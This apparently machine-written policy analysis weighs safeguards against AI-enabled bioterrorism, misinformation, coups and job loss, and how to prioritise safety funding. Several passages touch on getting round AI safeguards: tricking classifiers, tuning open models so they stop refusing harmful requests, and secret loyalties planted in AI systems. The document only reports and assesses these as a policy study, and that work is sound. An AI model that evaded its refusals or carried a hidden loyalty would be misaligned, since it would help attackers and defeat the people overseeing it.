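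The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues calculated that having them within 100 days would have saved a further 8.3 million lives. Their model covers one fairly mild virus, and an attacker might choose or design a pathogen that existing methods of making vaccines handle badly. Cleaning indoor air doesn't require knowing the pathogen in advance. In a study of Italian schools by Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues, classrooms with strong mechanical ventilation had far fewer COVID-19 infections than those that relied on windows, although schools with good ventilation may have differed in other ways.

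### A forecast with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the best-known attempt to estimate how much these safeguards might reduce risk. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

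| Condition | Experts' median for one year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with 1.25% rather than 1.5%, because the experts considered safeguards only in the influenza scenario. The safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). That would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year, and more if the typical epidemic killed far more than 100,000 people.

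The 0.4% figure depends on demanding measures. Developers would have to keep all the most capable models on their own computers and protect them against being tricked, and the major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders. None of these measures is fully in place.

One of the dangerous conditions has already been met. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team on the virology test, which most of the experts hadn't expected before 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply a current risk of about 1.5% a year. But the experts may have seen the test as a sign of much broader ability, and might have given a lower figure if they had known how soon a model would pass it.

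Laboratory evidence has since made forecasters slightly less worried. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned a different group before and after the trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. The group's median forecast for the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which most safeguards on AI would do little to prevent.

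### Models that nobody can recall

Much of this protection disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it privately, where no company can check conversations or ban users. The copies cannot be withdrawn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of such risks irreversible and the safeguards relatively easy to remove. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models that users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests.

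Closed models are more capable than downloadable ones, but Casper estimates their lead at only about six months. If that is right, the classifiers on a new closed model delay wide access to its abilities by about that long. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. With a six-month lag, downloadable models would have reached a similar level of general ability by about August. Their ability in biology may lag further behind, especially if developers filter the training data, but few developers publish enough to tell.

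There are good arguments for openness. Outside researchers can inspect open models and find flaws that a company missed, and Hugging Face's staff needed one to investigate the attack on their systems. Open models also make it harder for a few people to monopolise advanced AI. Filtering before release is attractive because it keeps most of these benefits. The Singapore Consensus also calls for worst-case testing before release, in which testers retrain a model to see what harm it could do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cautions that researchers have studied defences for open models less than those for closed ones.

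Filtering and testing don't help if a developer in another country skips them. Safeguards on closed models then mainly delay harm, and a six-month delay is valuable only if governments use it for measures that don't depend on the model, such as screening DNA orders or stockpiling masks.

### Labels, warnings and corrections

Open models also limit what developers can do about fabricated pictures and recordings, since a propagandist can use a model that leaves no trace in what it produces. Labels of origin are meant to solve part of this problem by recording that AI made something, either in data attached to the file or in a hidden pattern. They work only if platforms pass the information on to viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real.

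Labelling content as AI-generated may not have the intended effect, even when people see the label. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. The effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, AI-written arguments moved Americans' views of policies by about 10 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who saw a label naming AI as the author believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how persuasive they found the argument.

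Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with more than 14,000 participants and found that warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. The warnings helped even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts of a misleading post on X fell by 46% once a correction written by other users appeared beneath it. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposts came before the correction. The delay before a correction appears would matter most for a false story released just before an election.

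### Making chatbots and platforms less harmful

Developers can train a chatbot not to flatter, deceive or encourage dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally dependent users by about 80%. OpenAI defined and measured "unsatisfactory" itself, and the figure does not show whether anyone became less dependent. The Turkish trial of a chatbot that gave hints is better evidence because it measured the harm itself, which few studies do.

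One possible rule for limiting persuasion, suggested by the experiments with champion debaters, is that chatbots in political conversations should reply no faster and at no greater length than a person would. A developer could adopt this rule, but a campaign that runs its own model wouldn't. The rule would also weaken useful persuasion. For example, Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

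Changes to what platforms show people have had mixed results. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Removing the worst offenders looks more promising. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that misinformation on Twitter declined after the company banned about 70,000 accounts in January 2021, although the end of the unrest at the Capitol may explain part of the drop.

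### Who may give orders to powerful AI

Nobody has measured how well any safeguard would prevent an AI-enabled coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and to let outsiders audit those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to adopt rules on what officials and soldiers may use AI for. The audits at least have some experimental support from the exercise by Marks and colleagues, but a leader could still defeat an audit by controlling the auditors' access.

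Ordinary constitutional checks have a longer record. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 legislators had climbed fences or slipped past the soldiers and voted unanimously to end it. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. In a study of many countries, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found that democracies were less likely to decline, and less likely to collapse once a decline had begun, where courts could restrain the government. Countries with strong courts differ from others in many ways, so the courts may not explain all of the difference.

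In the Korean case, many soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force against legislators. If the troops had been AI-controlled machines that obeyed the president, parliament might never have assembled enough members to vote. A law forbidding such machines from obeying unlawful orders would help only if someone other than the president could verify how they were built.

### Why a safer model won't save a job

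A developer can do even less about unemployment. A request to translate a contract looks the same whether it comes from a translator using AI to work faster or from a client who has stopped hiring her. If the model refused both requests, the client could use a different model. Chin recommends customer checks and better model security against deliberate misuse, but public policy and regulation for structural risks.

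The developer could publish data on which tasks its customers automate, which would give governments and students some warning. Employers and, above all, the state would still have to help people who lose their work.

### Retraining and wage insurance

General retraining has a poor record. Mathematica, a research company, ran a randomised trial of the main US programme at 28 local sites. After 30 months, people assigned to receive funding for training earned no more than those who got only help with finding a job.

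Programmes that prepare people for particular industries do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of several such programmes in the United States. The programmes select applicants carefully, teach skills that local employers want and help participants find work, and they raised earnings by 12% to 34% after training. Participants in Year Up, which trains young adults for office jobs in fields such as IT and finance, still earned more than a comparison group seven years later. These office jobs are now among the most exposed to AI, so a future programme would need to choose different ones, and choosing is harder when nobody knows what AI will be able to do by the time the course ends.

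People who lose long-held jobs are a closer comparison to workers displaced by AI. Benjamin Hyman studied American workers who applied for help after losing their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so similar people got different decisions partly by chance. Those who received retraining and extended benefits earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end, possibly because the skills they learned had gone out of date.

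Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, an offer to cover 75% of the loss for up to two years raised the share of displaced workers who found full-time work within six months by about four percentage points. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later found that an American scheme for workers over 50 got people back to work sooner and probably paid for itself.

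That scheme covered half the difference, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. A translator whose pay fell from $40,000 to $20,000 would use up the whole amount in the first year. If her pay never recovered, she would lose $400,000 over 20 years, of which the insurance would have replaced 2.5%. Wage insurance suits temporary or modest falls in pay, but it does little for workers whose pay has halved permanently.

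### Cash for everyone

Giving people cash doesn't require predicting which jobs will survive. In the largest recent American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Recipients spent more on what they needed. In the first year they were also less stressed and had more secure access to food, but both benefits faded, and their physical health didn't improve.

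Cash can do far more where people are very poor. In Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households and estimated that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, with very little inflation. Michael Walker and colleagues reported in 2025 that infant mortality in the recipient households fell by nearly half. These results matter for countries where AI could remove cheap labour as a route out of poverty. But foreign donors funded the payments in Kenya, and a poor country without its own AI companies would probably need foreign money too.

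The pandemic was the closest thing to a test of income support during mass job loss. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, the highest since the 1930s. Yet the share of Americans in poverty fell by 2.6 percentage points that year to 9.1%, according to the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts government benefits, because Congress sent out large payments. A rich country can therefore protect incomes when employment suddenly collapses. But the government borrowed much of the money, and people expected most of the jobs to come back.

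### Taxes on capital and computing, and wider ownership

Permanent payments need a lasting source of revenue. Giving $1,000 a month to each of roughly 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. More than four fifths of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which depend mainly on wages. If AI reduced wages, more people would need the payments while the tax revenue available to fund them fell.

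An alternative is to tax capital more. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, which encourages employers to automate even when a machine is barely better than a person. Higher taxes on capital also have a drawback, because owners can respond by declaring less wealth. In Switzerland, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that cutting a wealth tax by one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43% within six years, and that people moving house explained only a small part of the increase. Trammell and Patel's proposed global tax would make it harder to avoid tax by moving wealth abroad, but there is no global authority to collect it.

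A tax on computing would be harder to avoid within a country, since data centres are large and need a lot of electricity. It would also affect wages directly if Restrepo's limit on pay is right. If a tax raised the price of a unit of computing from 50 to 60 cents, the accountant whose pay for negotiating was capped at $20 an hour could charge $24. Everyone who used AI would pay higher prices, including people who use it for medical advice, and companies might move their computing abroad. These predictions come from theory and have not been tested in a trial or by any country.

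Wider ownership would give people income from capital before any tax. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into an investment fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A national fund that owned shares in AI companies could work the same way. It would have to be much larger to replace wages, and a government would have to buy the shares before they became too expensive or persuade the owners to give them up.

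### What changes when everyone needs help at once

Trials usually compare a few hundred or a few thousand people with others in the same economy, so a job can count as a gain even if someone else would otherwise have got it. If ten people apply for one vacancy, a good course can help its graduate get the job, but nine people remain unemployed. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in France by varying the share of young job-seekers who got intensive help across 235 areas. Those who got help were more likely to find stable work, but the gains faded within about a year and came partly at the expense of those who didn't get help. Others lost out more where jobs were scarce, as they would be almost everywhere after mass displacement.

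Cash doesn't have this problem, because one person's payment doesn't take away another's. But participants in the American trial knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. Nobody knows how people would behave if the payments were for life and there was no job to keep. Prices could also change if every household received the same amount. Landlords in crowded cities could raise rents, for example, whereas 1,000 recipients spread over several counties had no noticeable effect on rents.

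The measures below have the most direct evidence in each family, and each depends on a condition that the worst cases would remove.

| Family | Main actor | Best-measured measure | Size of effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | AI developers, with DNA suppliers and governments | Classifiers on closed models | Successful attempts to trick the model fell from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's test | No protection once people can download a comparable model |
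| Social | Platforms, with developers, courts and legislatures | Warnings from fact-checkers | Belief in false headlines fell by 28% and willingness to share them by 25% | Warnings often come late, and no one has measured a safeguard against an AI-enabled coup |
| Economic | Governments | Training for particular industries | Earnings rose by 12% to 34% | It needs industries that are still hiring people |

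## Where additional safety work does most good

Whether the next million dollars should go to preventing epidemics, coups or unemployment depends on what it would add to existing work on each.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed the usual framework for this choice around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. It adds importance, which is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, to tractability and neglectedness. Multiplied together, the three give the good done per extra dollar, or per extra year of work:

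good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose a problem kills 1,000 people a year and receives $10 million a year in funding. If doubling its funding would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the extra $10 million would save 100 lives, or one for every $100,000. If the problem already received $100 million a year and doubling its funding still prevented a tenth of the deaths, saving each life would cost $1 million.

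Neglect matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa, where expanding coverage in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 prices. Other organisations have since paid for most of those vaccines, and today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life saved.

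The formula's results depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. In an extreme case, one particular translator in Manila who loses her job would look highly neglected because nobody has a budget for her, but that isn't a reason to help her over another translator in the same position.

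### Tractable, measurable, cheap and popular

A problem can be tractable even if people can't measure progress on it. Anthropic measured how often its classifiers stop attempts to trick a model, but nobody knows how much the classifiers reduce the chance of an epidemic. The effect of a law against AI soldiers that obey only the president is almost impossible to test, yet such a law might prevent far more harm than the classifiers do. 80,000 Hours points out that funding only work backed by rigorous evidence would rule out research and advocacy, which have been among the most powerful ways of doing good.

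Measures that take little effort can also achieve little. The physicist David MacKay calculated that if nobody in Britain ever left a phone charger plugged in, the country would save at most 0.01% of its energy. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data also takes little effort, but it does little good if the developer of a comparable model doesn't do the same.

The amount of current work on a problem doesn't show how tractable it is. Mass immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already fund it, so the next donor may add little. Few people work directly on preventing ageing, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. Neglect is a good sign only if people neglect the problem for a bad reason, such as that its victims can't vote or haven't been born.

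### An epidemic and a million lost jobs

The following comparison counts only deaths. Several of its figures are invented, as marked.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the epidemic | 100,000 | Minimum size in the 2025 biosecurity forecast |
| Yearly chance without safeguards | 1.5% | The same forecast, if AI matches top virologists |
| Yearly chance with safeguards | 0.4% | The same forecast, for a slightly different scenario |
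| Workers who lose their jobs | 1 million, for certain | Invented |
| Normal yearly death rate | 0.4% | Roughly the rate for Americans aged 45 to 54 |
| Rise in the death rate | One half | Low end of the first-year range in the Pennsylvania study |
| Share of extra deaths that a policy prevents | One quarter | Invented |
| Cost of the safeguards and of the policy | Equal | Invented |

The safeguards reduce the chance of an epidemic by 1.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 1,100 lives a year. Among the million workers, 6,000 die in a year instead of the usual 4,000, and the policy prevents 500 of those 2,000 extra deaths.

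That lead depends heavily on the estimates of risk and cost. Using the forecast's matching figure of 1.25% for the chance without safeguards lowers the number of lives saved from 1,100 to 850. If the chance is 0.2%, as a different group estimated after the novice laboratory trial, even perfect safeguards would save only 200 lives, and the jobs policy would do better. The jobs policy also does better if the safeguards cost more than 2.2 times as much.

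The assumptions about how many people the epidemic kills and how long the job losses last matter much more. The epidemic could kill 10 million people, and the job losses could be permanent. For permanent losses, the table below keeps the death rate 50% higher for 20 years and ignores ageing. This gives 40,000 extra deaths, of which the policy prevents 10,000.

| | Job losses last a year | Job losses are permanent |
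|---|---|---|
| Epidemic kills 100,000 | Safeguards save 1,100, jobs policy 500 | Safeguards save 1,100, jobs policy 10,000 |
| Epidemic kills 10 million | Safeguards save 110,000, jobs policy 500 | Safeguards save 110,000, jobs policy 10,000 |

The estimate of 10,000 lives is probably too high, because in Pennsylvania the extra mortality had fallen to 10% to 15% after 20 years. If it were 12.5% throughout, the policy would save 2,500 lives, still more than the safeguards against the smaller epidemic. But this assumes that one year's spending prevents 20 years of harm, as successful retraining might. If the government had to pay every year, the policy would save 500 lives for each year's spending, and whether the harm was permanent would not affect the ranking.

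The 110,000 figure is also doubtful, since an epidemic a hundred times as deadly is presumably less likely. If the safeguards reduced its probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, the jobs policy would do more good in the bottom right-hand corner. The same would be true if more than 11 million people lost their jobs permanently. Including lost income strengthens the case for the jobs policy. At $20,000 a year each, a million workers would lose $400 billion over 20 years, and preventing a quarter of that is worth about 7,000 more lives at $14.2 million a life.

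The ranking therefore depends mainly on how deadly the worst epidemics are and whether one-off help can prevent lasting job loss. Another survey on whether the yearly risk is 1.25% or 1.5% would not settle the ranking.

### Is biology where AI safety work achieves most?

The case for putting biological harms first is that misuse is recognisable, an attacker has to get past a small number of companies, and researchers can test the safeguards.

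Filters are least able to tell malicious users from legitimate ones where the danger is greatest. Skilled biologists are the greater worry, and their questions look like ordinary science. None of the five cases Anthropic published showed a clear intention to do harm. To stop the most dangerous requests, filters would also have to block a lot of legitimate research. Misuse is still easier to recognise than a request that will lead to somebody losing their job.

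A small number of companies is an advantage only if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose 38 DNA suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of catching a disguised order. Someone who tried them all would still have a 98% chance of getting it past at least one. But on average about 34 suppliers would catch it, and if they shared their warnings quickly enough, the order might be stopped before delivery. This favours funding a shared warning system over slightly improving each supplier's screening software.

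The strongest argument for more work on biological safeguards is that people can test them. After AI-designed proteins got past DNA screening software, its makers could improve the software and test it again. Nobody can test safeguards against a coup this way. Even a test of a single step helps people avoid spending years on a safeguard that fails.

The argument is convincing for companies that run closed models and for DNA suppliers. It is weaker for AI safety work in general, because once a comparable model can be downloaded, most of the remaining protection comes from screening, vaccines and clean air. Those are good investments, but AI researchers may have little to contribute to them.

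### Whether economic and political harm are neglected

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing fast. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the main funders, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice, include many guesses, and don't show how much goes to each kind of harm. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its commitments for technical safety, security and training new people were $168 million in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and rose to $351 million in 2025.

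The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that offers more detail, distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29.4 million of the fund's $34 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The AI figure may include work on biological misuse.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.1 million in its main round. This included $31.2 million through its Freedom Track, although the fund had expected that track to distribute only $2 million to $4 million. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that the Freedom Track is for people who care about protection from arbitrary interference by those in power. The fund recommended $8 million through its Fairness Track, which is closer to concerns about inequality. Evaluators on every track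 could consider any eligible application, so these sums don't correspond exactly to political and economic harm. Still, they suggest that political harm is becoming less neglected.

Economic harm is less neglected than this kind of funding alone suggests. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million call from Coefficient Giving for work on AI and human wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Governments spend vastly more than all these funders on benefits, training and schools. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort, because it reduces the problem without being aimed at it. A foundation that paid for ordinary retraining would add a tiny amount to a huge budget.

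Additional safety work could achieve more by working out what governments should do if wages fall permanently, which most of the current budget does not address. For example, if a $5 million research project had a 1% chance of making $100 billion of public spending 1% more useful, its expected benefit would be $10 million. Both percentages are invented, and if each were half as large, the expected benefit would be $2.5 million, less than the project's cost.

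People who want more work on these harms also argue that they are hard to reverse. This argument is a good reason to act early against a lasting dictatorship, since opponents may be unable to act later. It applies less to falling wages, which a working democracy can offset with taxes and payments. Job losses also create pressure for a response because millions of voters notice them, while a secret loyalty inside an AI system creates none, and the people best placed to remove it may benefit from it.

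Irreversibility makes a harm more important but not more tractable. If protection against coups were as important as biosecurity but received a tenth as much money, the next dollar would do more good there as long as the work was more than a tenth as tractable. Nobody knows whether it is, which is a reason to spend some money finding out, particularly on audits for hidden loyalties, which have at least worked in an exercise.

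### What leaders in the field would change

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting of leading figures in existential risk work said how they would change the allocation of resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they gave an average score of 0.78 to preventing people from using AI to take power, and 43 wanted more work on it. Preventing takeovers by AI systems averaged −0.14, mainly because of low scores from respondents who expected advanced AI to arrive later.

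Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent wanted the community to put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas those agencies might themselves contribute to authoritarian rule.

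These answers concern changes to current spending, so they don't mean that respondents think a takeover by AI systems is the smaller danger. It was also unclear whether more money for one harm had to come from another. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated essays favouring work on takeovers by humans. The organisers replied that participants had helped choose the essays by voting and that many people probably answered before reading them. The survey is useful evidence of what one influential group thinks it has neglected, but it doesn't represent everyone who studies AI's harms, such as labour economists, hardly any of whom would attend such a meeting.

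### Different answers for different people

The Delphi panel assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. It judged users and the public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The actors who meet each criterion can differ a great deal for the same harm.

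An AI company should probably start with biological safeguards, since nobody else can put classifiers on its models. Only the company can let outsiders inspect those models for secret loyalties, too. Its leaders have less reason to examine their own power than to screen users' questions about viruses, so these audits shouldn't depend on their goodwill. The company can do little about wages beyond publishing which tasks its customers automate.

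A government has the widest choice of safety work. It can require DNA screening at modest cost, and only it can raise the taxes needed to support millions of people. Preparing income support makes most sense if ministers believe wages may fall permanently, because a new tax takes years to design and collect. The government may itself cause political harm, so legislatures and courts are better placed than ministers to limit what officials can order AI systems to do.

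A foundation does most good where companies and governments lack a reason to act, which suggests funding independent audits and plans for permanent job loss. Its independence also matters. Coefficient Giving donates the shares it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Money may not be the main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, says that hiring one fewer person to assess grants usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A harm can therefore be neglected even when plenty of funding is available for it.

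A researcher's ability in a field can matter more than which harm they work on. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A gifted labour economist who retrained as a mediocre virologist would probably do less good, even if biology were five times as important. The framework is more useful to a computer scientist who could work equally well on biological filters or hidden loyalties.

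### Competition for attention and money

Critics say that talk about extinction distracts from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, some read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

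The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, ratings of the immediate harms' impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall, and people in every group in it thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

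The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that reading about AI catastrophe makes people stop caring about jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI harm usually reinforces concern about others. But even if people can worry about several harms at once, institutions may still have to choose between them, since a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

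The evidence about institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported and notes that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes during the debate about existential risk. That shows legislators can deal with both, but they might have done more without the debate. Crowding out seems most likely in funding. The analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants gives the impression that AI has taken over a budget that used to include more work on nuclear war and other disasters, though it measures the earlier years in less detail.

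Campaigners may still have a reason to talk about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost work and damaged relationships. That concern could lead to stronger oversight of AI companies, which could also help against biological harm, but it could equally lead only to a law about redundancies.

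### Work that helps with several harms

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is essential for preventing loss of control, but its effect also depends on whose goals the system follows. A terrorist or a coup leader would want an obedient system, unless it also refused unlawful requests, so alignment helps with biological and political harm if it includes well-chosen refusals. It could make economic harm worse, because reliable AI makes employers more willing to replace staff.

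Slowing the release of more capable models would address a wider range of harms. An extra year would give DNA suppliers time to install better software, courts time to set rules for police use of AI, and workers time to change careers, but it would help little if governments did nothing in that time. Slowing down would also delay new medicines, and if only one company did it, its rivals could take its customers.

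The choice between broad and specialised safety work depends partly on how much of the total harm the specialised work addresses. Suppose one programme reduces all three harms by 5%, and another at the same cost reduces only biological harm by 12%. The specialised programme is better if biological harm makes up more than about 42% of the total. Someone who thinks the worst epidemics outweigh all other harms should therefore prefer it, but someone who thinks the three harms are of similar size should prefer the broad programme, because biological harm would then be only about a third of the total.

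### A portfolio or a single priority

80,000 Hours recommends that a large group working together spread its people over several problems, although one person can focus on only one or two. The main reason is diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar spent on reducing a harm equals the harm's weight (its importance times its tractability) divided by what people already spend on reducing it.

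| Harm | Weight | Current spending | Relative value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $80 million | 0.75 |
| B | 30 | $10 million | 3 |
| C | 10 | $10 million | 1 |

With $100 million in total, the best split is $60 million for A, $30 million for B and $10 million for the third, in proportion to their weights. The next $20 million should all go to B, although A has twice its weight. A donor with $1 million should therefore give it all to B, even though the field as a whole should fund all three. Much of the disagreement over whether to fund a portfolio or a single priority disappears once people say whether they are allocating one donor's money or the whole field's.

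If a donor's best guess is that B does three times as much good per dollar as C, giving half of a small grant to C lowers the expected benefit, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting the grant. Uncertainty does justify spending on C if the work might reveal that C's weight is really 50, because other donors could then move much larger sums to it. Uncertainty is also a reason for a field to keep some expertise in every harm, since nobody can train a team of virologists or tax economists within a month of a surprise.

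Funders can also divide money among too many projects. According to 80,000 Hours, when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, each additional person sometimes contributes more than the last. A $1 million grant might support one small team for two or three years, but a third of that may not be enough to hire the people a project needs.
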